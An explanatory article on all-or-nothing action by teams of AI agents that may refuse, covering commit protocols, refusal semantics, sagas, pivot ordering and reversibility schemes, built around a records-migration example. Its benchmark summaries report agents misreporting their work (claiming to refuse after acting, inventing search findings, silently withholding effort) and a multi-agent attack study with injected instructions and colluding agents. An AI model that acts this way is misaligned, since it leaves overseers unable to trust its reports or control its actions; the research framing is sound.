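# All-or-nothing action by teams of AI agents when any member may refuse

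## The problem and a worked case

All-or-nothing action, which computer scientists call atomicity, means that either every step of a job takes effect or none does. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) traces the idea to contract law, where a deal binds all the parties or none. One of Gray's examples is a wedding, at which the minister asks each partner in turn and pronounces them married only if both agree. An escrow officer plays the same role in a sale between parties who distrust one another. Database designers adopted the idea so that a bank transfer could not debit one account without crediting the other. It now also matters for AI agents, because they act in the outside world, often in teams whose members work for different owners, and any member may decline to do its share.

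### Moving the customer records

Suppose a company is moving its customer records from one hosting firm to another. The new host has already loaded a copy, but it will keep that copy only if it receives a set-up fee within a week. Otherwise it wipes the copy. Three steps remain, each in the hands of a different AI agent:

- The payment agent works for the company. It pays the fee, which is non-refundable.
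- The deletion agent works for the old host. It erases the old copy for good.
- The notice agent works for a mailing firm. It emails the customers that the new host now holds their data and that the old host has erased its copy.

Nobody can undo any of these three steps. Each one either happens or does not, so there are eight possible outcomes.

| Fee paid | Old copy erased | Customers told | Result |
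|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Acceptable. The company stays with the old host and has lost nothing. |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Acceptable. The move is complete. |
| Yes | No | No | The fee is gone, and two firms hold the data while the customers know of only one. |
| No | Yes | No | The records are lost. The old host has erased its copy and the new host wipes the unpaid one. |
| No | No | Yes | The customers have read about a move that never took place. |
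| Yes | Yes | No | The new host has the records, but the customers still send their requests to the old one. |
| Yes | No | Yes | The customers believe that the old host has erased their data, and it has not. |
| No | Yes | Yes | The records are lost, and the customers have an email that places them safely with the new host. |

Some of the six partial outcomes are worse than others. If only the notice is missing, the mailing firm can send it a day late with little harm. If the old host has erased its copy and the fee is unpaid, the company must pay by the end of the week or lose the records permanently.

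Each agent controls one column of this table and cannot see the other two. The deletion agent erases the old copy in four of the rows and leaves it alone in the other four, and only one row in each group is acceptable. Doing nothing is safer for the records, but it can still lead to an unacceptable outcome. If the other two agents have gone ahead, leaving the old copy in place makes the email false.

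### Agents, tool calls and owners

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model, a system trained to produce text, that works on a task in repeated cycles. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) divides each cycle into a context, an action and feedback. The context is everything the model receives, including a list of the tools it may use. The action is a call to one of those tools. The model writes a request in a fixed format, for instance to send a certain message to a certain address, and ordinary software carries it out. The feedback is the result, which the software adds to the next context. Because the model itself only writes text, it pays fees and erases files through tool calls.

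*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes how all-or-nothing action goes wrong even with a single agent. In its example, an agent books a flight, a hotel room and a car for a holiday, then emails the traveller to confirm. The traveller can get a refund for the flight and cancel the hotel for a fee, but nobody can unsend the email. Common agent frameworks treat each tool call as settled as soon as it returns a result, so if a later step fails, the earlier ones have already taken effect.

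Teams also raise the question of who gives the orders. Some teams are large. *CoAgent* (2026) mentions a product, Kimi Agent Swarm, that coordinates up to a hundred agents on one job. As long as one owner runs all the agents, a lead agent can tell the others what to do. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic sets out how its model Claude should treat such instructions (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). Claude's "principals" are those on whose behalf it acts and whose instructions carry weight. A Claude model that directs subagents is a principal for them. Claude need not follow instructions from an agent that negotiates for somebody else, because that agent is not its principal. Claude should treat commands inside a document or a tool result only as information.

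So if the deletion agent ran on Claude, a message from the payment agent saying that the fee is paid and the erasure should start would be evidence for it to weigh. This is inconvenient for the company, but a deletion agent that obeyed any agent that wrote to it would be worse, because a stranger could get it to erase any customer's records. The constitution describes what Anthropic intends and acknowledges that training may fall short of it.

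The common standard for messages between agents of different firms rests on the same separation. Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* aims to let agents work together without access to each other's internal state. According to Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, more than 150 organisations support the standard, and an agent that delegates work through it sees a public description of the other agent, a task number and the states the task passes through, but not the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. One of those states is "rejected", which Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines as the agent's decision not to perform the task. The agent can make that decision at the start or at any later point when it finds that it "can't or won't proceed". The company's software can send the deletion agent a message, check the task's status or cancel the task, but the standard has no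 operation that makes the other agent continue.

An agent's agreement also does not always bind its company. *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents* (2026) holds that two agents confirming a deal with each other cannot replace the approval their companies require. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026) gives the example of an airline whose agent looks for hotel rooms after a flight disruption. The hotel's agent must set rooms aside before it confirms, each side keeps its own records, and a late confirmation can leave the airline unsure whether it is already committed.

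### Votes, decisions and failures

In distributed computing, the payment, deletion and notice agents are called participants because each has its own step to carry out. Each participant votes yes or no on whether it will do its step if all the others will do theirs. The coordinator is the program or agent that collects the votes and records the decision. In the records move, the company would probably run it. The decision is either to commit, so that all the participants go ahead, or to abort, so that none does.

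*Distributed Recovery*, a chapter of a 1987 textbook on databases by Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman, sets five conditions for any procedure that turns votes into a decision. In plain words:

1. No two members of the team reach different decisions.
2. Nobody goes back on a decision after reaching it.
3. The team commits only if every vote was yes.
4. If every vote was yes and nothing failed, the team commits.
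5. If repairs end all the failures and no new ones occur for long enough, everyone reaches a decision in the end. (This covers only the kinds of failure for which the designers built the procedure.)

The first condition forbids two different decisions but does not require every participant to reach one, because a participant may break down and never return. The third lets any agent stop the move with a single no. Without the fourth, a procedure that always aborts would satisfy the others, and no company would ever change hosts. The fifth sets no deadline.

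All five conditions are about decisions. For a database, that is nearly enough, because each site carries out the decision on its own data with software built for the purpose. But when the deletion agent learns that the team has committed, it must still make a tool call to carry out the erasure. The call may fail, or the agent may decline to make it.

Computer scientists sort failures by how badly a participant can behave. In a crash failure, the participant works correctly until it stops. *Distributed Recovery* assumes that all failures are of this kind and says that the correctness of its protocols depends on the assumption. It acknowledges that this idealises real machines, but says that careful testing and spare hardware can bring them close. In an arbitrary failure, also called a Byzantine failure, a participant may do anything, including lie. A deletion agent that reports the old copy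 erased when it is still there has failed in this way, whether it lied deliberately or misread the result of its own tool call. An agent that openly votes no has not failed in either sense.

Crash failure is a reasonable assumption for database servers that one company has bought and tested, but it is much harder to defend for agents of three firms. *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents* does not assume that the other side's agent is honest, and it does not treat even the output of a firm's own language model as established fact.

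### How long to wait for an answer

A coordinator that has asked for a vote and heard nothing must eventually stop waiting. *Distributed Recovery* says it should wait 2*d* + *p*, where *d* is the longest a message can take to travel one way and *p* is the longest the recipient can take to process it and reply. Communication is synchronous if such bounds exist and the participants know them, and asynchronous if message or reply times have no known bound. Theorists also study a middle case, partial synchrony, in which a bound exists but nobody knows it, or starts to hold only at some unknown moment.

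If a process in a synchronous system hears nothing within the time limit, it can conclude that the other side has crashed or the connection has broken. A process in an asynchronous system can't conclude this from silence, because there is no such limit. Fischer asks whether the silent process is dead or will come back and affect the outcome (*Distributed Systems Part 2*, lecture slides, University of Freiburg).

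Suppose the coordinator tells the payment agent to pay the fee and gets no reply. The instruction may never have arrived, or the agent may have paid and then crashed before it could report. These cases are different rows of the table, but the coordinator cannot tell them apart. Having the network report lost messages does not help, because those reports can get lost too.

For databases, according to the textbook, the right limit is hard to calculate, but one can usually find a value that works well most of the time. Finding one is harder for agents, mostly because of *p*. According to *CoAgent*, they may run for hours or even days. Ghumare warns that a standard A2A request keeps the caller waiting until the task ends or pauses, which suits a five-second answer but not a twenty-minute research job. A2A also has a state in which the agent has stopped to wait for further input from its user,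 and no engineer can put a bound on how long someone at the old host will take to approve the erasure.

If the coordinator sets the time limit too low, it gives up on a participant that was working normally. The company could write a deadline for votes into its contracts. That would settle what to do with a late vote, but the vote might still never arrive, and the coordinator still wouldn't know what a silent agent had already done. It is safer to treat a team of agents from several firms as asynchronous unless someone can show a bound on delays that holds.

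### Where the tools come from

Databases have faced this problem since the 1970s. Gray's *Notes on data base operating systems* (1978) cites an earlier text as the first public mention of two-phase commit, the protocol in which participants vote before anyone acts. Researchers took up the problem for agent software in 2025 and 2026. *SagaLLM* (2025) gave teams of language-model agents a way to compensate for completed steps when a plan fails. *Cordon* (2026) holds back an agent's external effects until software has checked the whole task, and Atomix holds the holiday email until the transaction commits. *CoAgent*, however, finds that two classic methods for keeping simultaneous database work from colliding both fall short when agents do the work. These systems would also be hard to apply to the records move. Atomix, for example, is a single-process prototype that works only if every tool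 call with an outside effect passes through its own software. One owner can arrange that for its own agents, but the old host has little reason to let a departing customer install software that controls its deletion agent.

The company, the two hosts and the mailing firm therefore face three questions. What can anyone guarantee about the outcome if any agent may refuse and some may break down or lie? Who has to wait while the others decide, and for how long? Who may stop the move, and until when?

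## What a refusal is, and when an agent should make it

A participant refuses when it decides not to do its step and tells the rest of the team. The deletion agent refuses if it could erase the old copy but decides not to and answers no. If it lacks permission to erase anything, it is unable rather than refusing. If it decides not to erase the copy and tells nobody, the other agents receive no answer.

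### How a refusal looks from outside

A step can fail to happen for several other reasons, and some of them look the same to the other participants.

| What happens at the deletion agent | What the others can observe |
|---|---|
| **Refusal.** It could erase the copy and decides not to. | A no, perhaps with a reason |
| **Inability.** It lacks permission, or its tool fails. | A message that it cannot do the step, if it sends one |
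| **Crash.** It stops running. | Silence |
| **Slowness.** It is still working, or waiting for its own staff. | Silence, then a late answer |
| **Order to stop.** The old host halts it. | Silence, or a cancellation notice from the old host |
| **Broken promise.** It votes yes and then does not erase the copy. | A yes, and possibly a false report that the copy is gone |

Before anyone has acted, the coordinator has little need to distinguish a refusal from an inability or a missing vote, because all three end in an abort. The cause starts to matter once the team has committed. If the erasure tool is broken, staff at the old host can repair it or erase the copy by hand, and a crashed agent may only need a restart. Neither remedy works on an agent that has decided against the erasure. It will probably decide the same way after a restart, so somebody has to deal with its reason.

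An agent's wording often hides whether it is unwilling or unable to act. A2A's "rejected" state covers both. Language models also tend to phrase refusals as inabilities. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models' behaviour, gives the example of a customer who orders a car dealer's sales bot to sell a car for one dollar. The approved answer is "Sorry, I can't do that", although the bot could have made the offer. A coordinator would do better to ask for the vote and its cause separately, with "unable" and "unwilling" as different answers.

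An order to stop differs from a refusal because somebody else makes the decision, and the agent may have been willing to carry on. Askell and colleagues use the term "null action" both for a pause that Anthropic orders and for a refusal by Claude, and they count remaining passive as a way of refusing. Passivity is enough for a model that only has to avoid a forbidden act, but it is a poor way to refuse in a team because nobody can tell a passive agent from a crashed one.

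### Three borderline cases

Suppose the deletion agent blocks all logins to the old copy, then decides to go no further and reports this. It has refused, because the team agreed on an erasure and none has happened. The agent can undo what it did by restoring the logins. If it had erased half the records before stopping, its refusal would have come too late to keep the step from taking effect. The team therefore needs to settle beforehand which tool call counts as the step. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, does this by sorting tools into those that look things up, those that check things and those that change things. Only a call to a tool that changes something can count as the critical action.

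An agent that asks a question and waits has not refused, because it has not decided. Liu and colleagues count a request for clarification as a correct way to hold back, which makes sense when one agent works for one user who can answer. But a coordinator with two other agents waiting still has no vote from the agent that asked. The coordinator can set a rule that the question counts as a no once a deadline passes, but it still won't know what the agent would have decided. A question asked before the vote only delays the team. If the payment agent first asks after the old copy is gone, the records are at risk until somebody replies.

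A refusal is hardest to spot when an agent votes yes and then does the work badly. If the deletion agent overlooks a backup by mistake, its work is faulty but it has refused nothing. If it leaves the backup on purpose and reports the job done, it has broken its promise and hidden the fact. In both cases, the other participants see a yes followed by a false report. Askell and colleagues say that Claude may openly object to a task its principals give it, but should not sabotage the task or secretly withhold effort. An agent that votes yes and later declines openly also breaks its promise, but the team knows that it has refused.

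### The argument for refusing early

Askell and colleagues generally prefer that Claude raise concerns, ask for clarification or decline rather than intervene on its own judgment. They write that it should "ideally" raise concerns before it takes on a task, because an unfinished action can sometimes do more harm than a finished one or one that never began. They compare this to a surgeon, who should decline a doubtful operation beforehand instead of stopping partway through.

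The argument needs four premises, of which the text states only the first:

1. Stopping halfway can leave things worse than either finishing or never starting.
2. An agent that declines before it starts leaves things as they were.
3. Nobody else can finish or reverse the work once the agent drops it.
4. The agent has its reason for concern before it starts, or could find it by then.

The records move fits the first premise well. Losing the records is worse than staying with the old host and worse than moving.

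The second premise holds for a surgeon working alone, because the operation begins with that surgeon's first cut. It can fail for a member of a team. If the old host has already erased its copy, the payment agent is in the middle of the joint action before it has done anything. A closer comparison is a kidney transplant from a living donor, where the recipient's surgeon can no longer decline "before the operation" once another surgeon has removed the donor's kidney, even if the recipient hasn't been touched. For a team, raising concerns early has to mean doing so before anyone takes an irreversible step.

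The third premise holds better for some steps than for others. Staff at the mailing firm can send an email that the notice agent refuses to send, but nobody can restore the erased copy.

An agent should sometimes refuse even after the team has started. Suppose the outcome has value *n* if nobody starts, *h* if the work stops halfway and *c* if the team completes it, with *h* lower than *n*. Before the start, an agent should refuse if *c* is lower than *n*. Midway, it should refuse only if *c* is lower than *h*. So when *h* < *c* < *n*, an agent should refuse at the start but continue if the work is already halfway done.

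Suppose the new host's invoice is a fifth higher than its quote. If the payment agent notices this before anyone has acted, it should refuse until the host corrects the bill. If it notices after the erasure, it should pay, because refusing would lose the records, and the company can dispute the difference later. This gives a dishonest host a reason to send the larger invoice late. The notice agent, by contrast, should refuse even after the fee has been paid if it learns that the old copy still exists, because its email would then be false.

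### Reasons that appear only midway

The fourth premise is the weakest. An agent often cannot raise a concern beforehand because it does not have one yet. In the main example in Anthropic's own discussion, Claude is in the middle of a task when it comes across evidence that the business it works for is running a massive fraud. Instructions also tend to leave gaps. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes agents that fill in missing details as they work, and the problem may lie in a detail that nobody had settled at the start.

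In a team, a reason to refuse may also be visible only to someone who sees several steps together. Suppose the new host is abroad and the email promises customers that their data will stay in the country. The payment agent sees an ordinary invoice, the deletion agent sees a valid request from a departing customer, and the notice agent sees a routine announcement. None sees a reason to refuse, yet the move as a whole misleads the customers. Askell and colleagues warn that users may split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces to get it past Claude. When three firms share a job, it is split from the start, without anyone intending harm.

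It is hard to say how common such late reasons are in real work. In Liu and colleagues' test, 97 of the 263 reasons to hold back (37%) come to light only once the agent starts using its tools, but that share depends on the researchers' choice to include roughly equal numbers of tasks for each of eight kinds of reason.

OpenAI's rules deal more directly with work that stops partway. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI added two principles for agents in September 2025. The notes' summaries of later updates list no change to either, though the latest update, from August 2026, also included unspecified small edits. Under the first principle, an agent and its user should agree on which goals the agent may pursue, what costs and side effects are acceptable, and when it must pause for approval. The agent may not go beyond this scope without permission, even when doing so seems to be in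 the user's interest.

Under the second principle, which concerns side effects, OpenAI wants its models to prefer reversible actions. For example, a model asked to delete old promotional emails should offer to archive them instead. Before an irreversible action, models should prepare in case the plan fails or is cut short by a crash or an order to stop. Suggested precautions include backing up data, doing a dry run, and recording each action and how to reverse it.

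Anthropic's passage is about when an agent should speak up, and OpenAI's principle is about the state it leaves things in if it has to stop. They complement each other because a backup would help if the payment agent crashed after the erasure, while raising concerns early would not.

Still, OpenAI wrote these rules mainly for one agent and its user, and parts of them don't suit the records move. If the deletion agent kept a backup, the email to customers would be false. The rules also require every scope to include a timer, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope. If the payment agent's timer ran out just after the erasure, the agent would have to stop when stopping would do the most harm, so the company would have to set the timer later than the fee deadline. An agent that delegates work must also ensure that sub-agents and third parties keep to the same scope. The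 company can arrange this for its own agents, but it cannot impose its budget and deadlines on the old host.

A dry run offers a reply to the objection that reasons to refuse can emerge late. The payment agent can fill in the payment without submitting it, the deletion agent can list the files it would erase, and the notice agent can write the email without sending it. If every agent, or a reviewer whom all the firms accept, compares these drafts before the vote, they can see the foreign invoice and the promise to customers together while everyone can still refuse without harm. Cordon and Atomix, systems that hold back an agent's external effects, allow this kind of check.

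When an agent discovers a problem late, the cause is often just the order in which it worked. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, a user wants to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions contradict each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction, which they could have found beforehand by reading all the instructions.

Preparation cannot reveal every reason to refuse. A bank may block the payment only when the agent submits it, the new host may change its price after the review, and the old host may not want a mailing firm to see its file list. An agent may also see a reason to refuse and carry on anyway. In Liu and colleagues' test, when the reason emerged only during the work, 74% of the failures to hold back came after the agent had received the decisive information from a tool.

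### How well agents recognise a reason to refuse

Liu and colleagues built their test from pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The agent should carry out one task and hold back on the other, which differs in one detail. For example, a file's own data and the official register may show different versions as current. An agent scores only if it gets both tasks right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that acts at random scores at most 25%.

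The researchers tested 17 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%, and the average was 45.7%. Models went ahead in 80.6% of the cases where they should have, but held back in only 59.1% of the cases that called for it. They were no more careful when an action would change something. They correctly held back 58.5% of the time in those tasks, compared with 61.8% in tasks that only required a report.

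For a team, how agents fail matters as much as how often. In runs where they should have held back, agents did so and said so 59.9% of the time. In 19.7% of these runs they went ahead without objecting. In 17.8% they took no critical action but never said they were declining, which a coordinator could easily mistake for a crash or a slow reply. In the remaining 2.6% they took the action and then claimed to have refused. This is rare, but it would be very damaging in the records move, because the coordinator would record a refusal and call off the payment when the old copy was already gone.

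These results come from single agents, so they do not show how a team would perform. For a rough estimate, suppose three agents each have the average scores, make their mistakes independently and all see the reason to refuse. If any one of them could stop the action, the team would hold back in about 93% of the cases where it should, but also in about 48% of the cases where it should go ahead.

The assumptions are also generous. On 16 of the pairs, nearly every model handled the harmless version and at most one held back on the other version, so agents often miss the same problems. In the records move, each agent also sees only its own part. The models tested are at least a generation old by now, and newer ones may do better.

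### Refusals inside a team

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested teams of four agents in five fields, such as finance and law, on 300 tasks containing an attack and 100 harmless ones. Some attacks added a malicious instruction to the user's request or made it appear to come from someone in authority. Others made one or more agents work against the team.

The researchers ran ten models against six attacks in three team layouts built with Microsoft's AutoGen software, with 50 tasks for each combination. They sorted the results into four outcomes: the team refuses at once, refuses after some delay, tries to carry out the malicious task and fails, or carries it out. Delayed refusal, the outcome closest to a change of mind midway, was uncommon. It never occurred in about three quarters of the combinations, and its highest rate was 20%. Immediate refusals were also rare for most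 models, and teams usually either carried out the attack or tried and failed. In one case, an agent flagged a request to delete all of a school's quiz records as possibly malicious and then deleted them.

This is good evidence that putting several agents on a job does not by itself make them refuse when they should. It is weaker evidence about current teams, because the models were old ones such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and about ordinary work, because the only reasons to refuse were attacks. The scores also don't show what had already taken effect when the team refused, which matters most for an all-or-nothing action. For example, when two agents conspired, sometimes one completed its part of the malicious task and the other failed. Kavathekar and colleagues note that such cases lowered the attack's success rate, but a half-completed attack may be no better for the victim than a completed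 one.

### Whether other agents heed a refusal

A refusal is useful only if the other agents act on it. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, October 2026) studied something close to this. Its agents answered 557 questions using a search tool that covered 21 million Wikipedia passages, once with the relevant passages in place and once without them. An ordinary search tool returns its best matches even when none of them contains the answer. This one could instead reply that it had found nothing reliable, and the researchers made it do so whenever they had removed the passages.

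This made a large difference for three models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5. On questions without an answer in the index, they admitted not knowing 83.7% of the time, up from 24.4% with the ordinary tool, and their wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5%. Three other models barely changed. Search-R1, which was trained specifically to search, still admitted ignorance less than 1% of the time, and in 72% of its wrong answers it reported findings it had never received. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 admitted ignorance only 3.2% of the time, up from 1.4%, because they answered from memory. This was sometimes reasonable, since they were right in 39% of cases.

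The tool's wording also mattered. Haiku 4.5 admitted ignorance in 57% of cases when the tool reported finding nothing reliable, and in 81% when the message also included a suggestion to try another query or answer "unknown". It did so in only 29% when the tool returned its usual passages with a warning that they might be unreliable, about the same as with no warning. To get the others to heed its refusal, a participant should therefore give its reason, tell them what to do next, and send nothing that looks like a finished result.

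The study shows less about how agents treat a colleague's refusal. In the terms used here, the search tool reports an inability, because it has nothing to offer and makes no decision. The agents could also work around it by answering from memory, which risked only a wrong answer. Relying on memory can't replace erasing the old host's copy, although the notice agent could still send its email as if the copy had been erased.

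Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 responded better when their operator instructed them to answer "unknown" if they lacked supporting evidence, but that raised their rate only to 17.3%. If the deletion agent refuses, the company should not count on the payment agent to read the message and hold back. It is safer to have ordinary software block the payment until every agent has voted yes.

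## Actions that cannot be undone, and the order in which to take them

Blocking a payment until every agent has voted yes follows an old rule. In 1981 Gray divided a program's actions into three kinds, according to what the system must do about them if the job fails:

- Unprotected actions need no repair. Writing to a temporary file is an example.
- Protected actions are ones that the system can reverse, and must reverse if the job aborts. Most database updates are of this kind.
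- Real actions are final. Gray's examples are operations on cash dispensers and aeroplane wings.

For protected actions, the system logs each change and how to reverse it. Gray compares the log to the string Theseus unwound in the Labyrinth, which led him back to the entrance but could not revive the Minotaur. A real action cannot be undone, so the system records it and performs it only after the decision to commit. Each waiting action carries a number, so that if the system crashes partway through the list and restarts, it can discard duplicates.

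Cordon and Atomix apply the same rule to the tool calls of AI agents. In the records move, the fee, the erasure and the email are all real actions. Holding them back until every agent has voted prevents one from acting before another refuses. But the rule works only if every waiting action goes through once the team has decided, even if it takes several attempts. A bank can come close to ensuring this with cash dispensers it owns. The company cannot count on it, because an agent at another firm may still decline after the decision.

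Holding back also fails when one step needs the result of another. Gray describes a travel agent who arranges flights, cars and hotel rooms with separate businesses. Each booking is final once the business has confirmed it, so the travel agent can reverse it only with a second transaction, a cancellation. Gray proposed that each booking should return the details of the transaction that would cancel it, which the travel agent's system would keep in a log. If all else failed, the system might send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this".

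### Sagas and what they fail to restore

*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) builds a general method on this idea. A long transaction ties up parts of a database and delays shorter ones, so the method splits it into a sequence of short transactions, called a saga, and lets other work run between them. The system guarantees that either all the short transactions succeed or it runs compensating transactions to amend the partly completed work.

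A system might book a flight, a hotel room and a car for a holiday, in that order. If no car is available, it cancels the room and then the flight, working backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones. The failed car booking needs no compensating action if it had no effect, but it would need one if the rental firm had taken a deposit before reporting an error.

A saga is therefore weaker than all-or-nothing action. Each step takes effect immediately, so other people can see and respond to it before the saga fails. Somebody who found the hotel full may have booked elsewhere, and cancelling the room does not change that. The traveller may also have to pay a cancellation fee.

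Compensation can also erase changes that others have made in the meantime. Suppose an account holds $100, an agent adds $50 and somebody else then adds $20. If the agent's system undoes its step by restoring the old balance of $100, the other person's $20 disappears. If it subtracts $50 instead, the account correctly shows $120. For this reason, Gray recommends recording the change rather than the old and new values, but adds that no one knows how far this method extends beyond addition and subtraction.

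Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested several ways to undo an agent's action after someone else had made a later change. In eight tests, a second person edited a file after the agent, and restoring the saved original erased that person's work every time. A program that merged the versions removed only the agent's edit in the four cases where the two had changed different paragraphs, and left the file alone in the four where they had changed the same line. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added, yet the database then looked exactly as it had at the start. In Git, a tool for tracking versions of code, the undo command reversed a colleague's later change and left the agent's in place.

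The researchers designed these small cases to probe particular weaknesses, so they are not evidence of how often undo goes wrong. They do show that comparing the final state with the starting state is a poor test of whether an undo worked. In the records move, if the old host restored a three-day-old snapshot of its copy, any address a customer had changed since then would be lost.

Finally, somebody has to carry out each compensation. A hotel may refuse a cancellation, and so may the agent handling it. A saga can keep its guarantee only if every compensation it might need is certain to succeed eventually.

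### Letting language models write the compensations

In older systems, programmers write each compensation by hand, but *SagaLLM* assigns this work to language models. For each step in a plan, its software creates one agent to carry out the step and another to compensate for it. A separate validation agent checks the results, and if a check fails, a coordinator runs the compensations in reverse order. The paper's example is a $5,000 trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne, with two flights, two hotels and a train.

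The experiments, which ran in March 2025, used four planning problems and four models: Claude 3.7, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and o1. In one problem, a family must coordinate airport pickups and cooking for a 6 p.m. Thanksgiving dinner when one member's flight is delayed by three hours. Claude 3.7's new schedule left the oven unattended and moved dinner to 6:30, although the instructions ruled out both. In another problem, a traffic accident at 1:00 disrupts the trips before a wedding. DeepSeek R1's revised plan had a driver set off for the airport at 1:05, although he had already arrived there at 12:40.

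That mistake matters for sagas because a system needs an accurate record of what it has done to determine what to compensate for. To prevent the mistake, SagaLLM keeps an unchangeable log outside the model. The paper says that only SagaLLM handled the traffic alert correctly, although it also describes o1's plan as feasible. It supports the comparison with worked schedules and a table of ratings such as "rarely" and "always", but gives no success rates. The problems involved only schedules, so they did not test whether compensations written by a model work on real bookings.

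SagaLLM is also meant to return the system to its original state after a failure, but compensation cannot guarantee this. It makes its five bookings in the order of the journey, regardless of their cancellation terms. If the Berlin hotel gives no refunds and the train to Cologne is then full, cancelling the earlier bookings will not recover the money paid for the hotel.

### The pivot and the safe order

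The order of the steps matters when even one of them cannot be undone. In 1992, Mehrotra and colleagues distinguished three kinds of step. A step is compensatable if a later action can make up for it, and retriable if it is certain to succeed when repeated often enough. A pivot is neither, so it may fail permanently, and once it succeeds it cannot be undone.

These definitions combine two separate properties, which together determine where a step can go:

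| | Certain to succeed if repeated | May fail for good |
|---|---|---|
| **Can be compensated** | Anywhere | Before the pivot |
| **Cannot be compensated** | After the pivot | This is the pivot, and there can be only one |

The safe order is therefore compensatable steps first, then the pivot, then the retriable steps, because the team can respond to a failure at any point by either compensating for what it has done or finishing what remains. If a compensatable step fails, the team compensates for the steps before it and stops. If the pivot fails, it has had no effect, so the team can do the same. Once the pivot has succeeded, only retriable steps remain, and the team repeats each one until it succeeds.

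If the team takes a step that it cannot compensate for and a later step then fails for good, the team can neither finish nor go back. So every step that may fail for good has to come before every other step that lacks a compensation. A plan with two pivots, which are steps that may fail for good and also lack a compensation, cannot follow this order, because each pivot would have to come before the other.

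A traveller who wants a non-refundable flight and a non-refundable room has this problem. Whichever she buys first, the other may sell out before she can buy it. Buying both at the same moment doesn't help, since one purchase can succeed while the other fails. But if the hotel will hold a room for a day without charge, she can take the hold, buy the flight and then confirm the room. The hold is compensatable because she can release it, and it makes the confirmation practically certain, so the flight is the only pivot.

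Repeating a step must do no harm. If the payment agent gets no reply to a payment request and sends it again, the new host must recognise the second request as a duplicate, for example by a number like those Gray attached to waiting actions. The safe order also sets no time limit, so a step that succeeds on the fortieth attempt counts as retriable even if the customers wait a month for their email.

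### Where a possible refusal has to go

A step is not retriable if the agent responsible for it may refuse permanently, because repeated requests from the coordinator will probably not change that agent's decision. The team must either place such a step before the pivot or have a substitute agent ready to carry it out.

A substitute needs the necessary access and must have agreed to the job before the pivot. Another copy of the same model is a poor choice, because it will probably object for the same reason. Ordinary software that carries out a fixed instruction is better, since it makes no judgment. The drawback is that an agent's refusal after the pivot changes who performs the step but no longer prevents it, even if the agent has noticed something that everyone else missed.

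In its original form, the records move has up to three pivots, because any of the three agents may refuse its irreversible step. Substitutes reduce this number, since staff at the mailing firm can send the email and staff at the company can pay the fee. Only the old host can erase its copy. Making the erasure the pivot and paying the fee afterwards is therefore possible but risky, because the records would be lost if the bank then blocked the payment for good. The safe order depends on the later steps being retriable, so it is best to put last the steps that would do the least harm if they turned out not to be.

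### The records move in a safe order

The company can do better by changing the steps themselves. The payment agent authorises the fee on a card, which reserves the money without transferring it. The deletion agent schedules the erasure of the old copy, which the old host's storage software will carry out when the new host confirms that it has been paid.

| Step | Who carries it out | What happens if it fails for good |
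|---|---|---|
| 1. Place a hold for the fee | Payment agent | The company stays with the old host. |
| 2. Schedule the erasure | Deletion agent | The company releases the hold. |
| 3. Approve the email and place it in a queue | Notice agent | The old host cancels the erasure, and the company releases the hold. |
| 4. Collect the fee (the pivot) | New host | The team cancels the email and the erasure and releases the hold. |
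| 5. Erase the old copy | Old host's storage software, or its staff | This should not happen. The software or the staff try again. |
| 6. Send the email | Mailing firm's software, or its staff | This should not happen. The software or the staff try again. |

All three agents now make their decisions in the first three steps, while a refusal still does almost no harm. After the pivot, ordinary software does the work, with people ready to take over. The email comes last because it tells customers that the old host has erased its copy, which is false until step 5 is complete.

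A timer that erases the old host's copy after ten days unless someone cancels would be more dangerous. If the team called off the move and the cancellation got lost, the old host would destroy the company's only remaining copy. If the old host instead waits for confirmation of payment before erasing, a lost message leaves an extra copy that staff can erase later.

Collecting the fee has to come before the erasure for a similar reason. The card issuer may still reject the charge, or the hold may have expired. If the charge fails at step 4, the company just stays where it is. If the old copy were already gone, the company would have to find another way to pay by the end of the week.

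The new plan has drawbacks. The hold ties up the company's money until the new host collects. The old copy also has to stay usable until step 5 in case the move fails, so customers may keep changing their records there after the new host has loaded its copy. The firms must either block changes during that period or pass them on to the new host. The safe order protects the team from a refusal at step 2, but the old host controls its own storage software and could still stop the erasure at step 5, after the fee has been paid.

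### How researchers classify agents' actions

Before a team can put its steps in a safe order, somebody must judge which ones it can undo. In 2026 several groups proposed ways to sort agents' tool calls by how reversible they are. Zhai, Li and Wang, in *Revisable by Design*, use four classes and study what happens when a user's wishes change partway through a task. Kang, Cho and colleagues, in *POLAR*, use five tiers, and their software blocks a call if it finds no good enough way to reverse it. Waghmare and Sufi use five classes, R0 to R4, to determine when an agent must ask for approval. Yang, Pu and colleagues, in *Task-State Governance*, study agents that operate ordinary apps and mark their actions as reversible, compensatable or irreversible, so that users can see what they could still recover.

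The three more detailed schemes line up roughly as follows:

| Effect of the action | Zhai and colleagues | Kang and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Idempotent | No tier | R0 |
| Can be reversed exactly | Reversible | T1, or T2 if a stated condition holds | R1 |
| Can be made up for at some cost | Compensable | T3 | R2 |
| Needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort to repair | No separate class | No separate tier | R3 |
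| Cannot be repaired | Irreversible | T4 and T5 | R4 |

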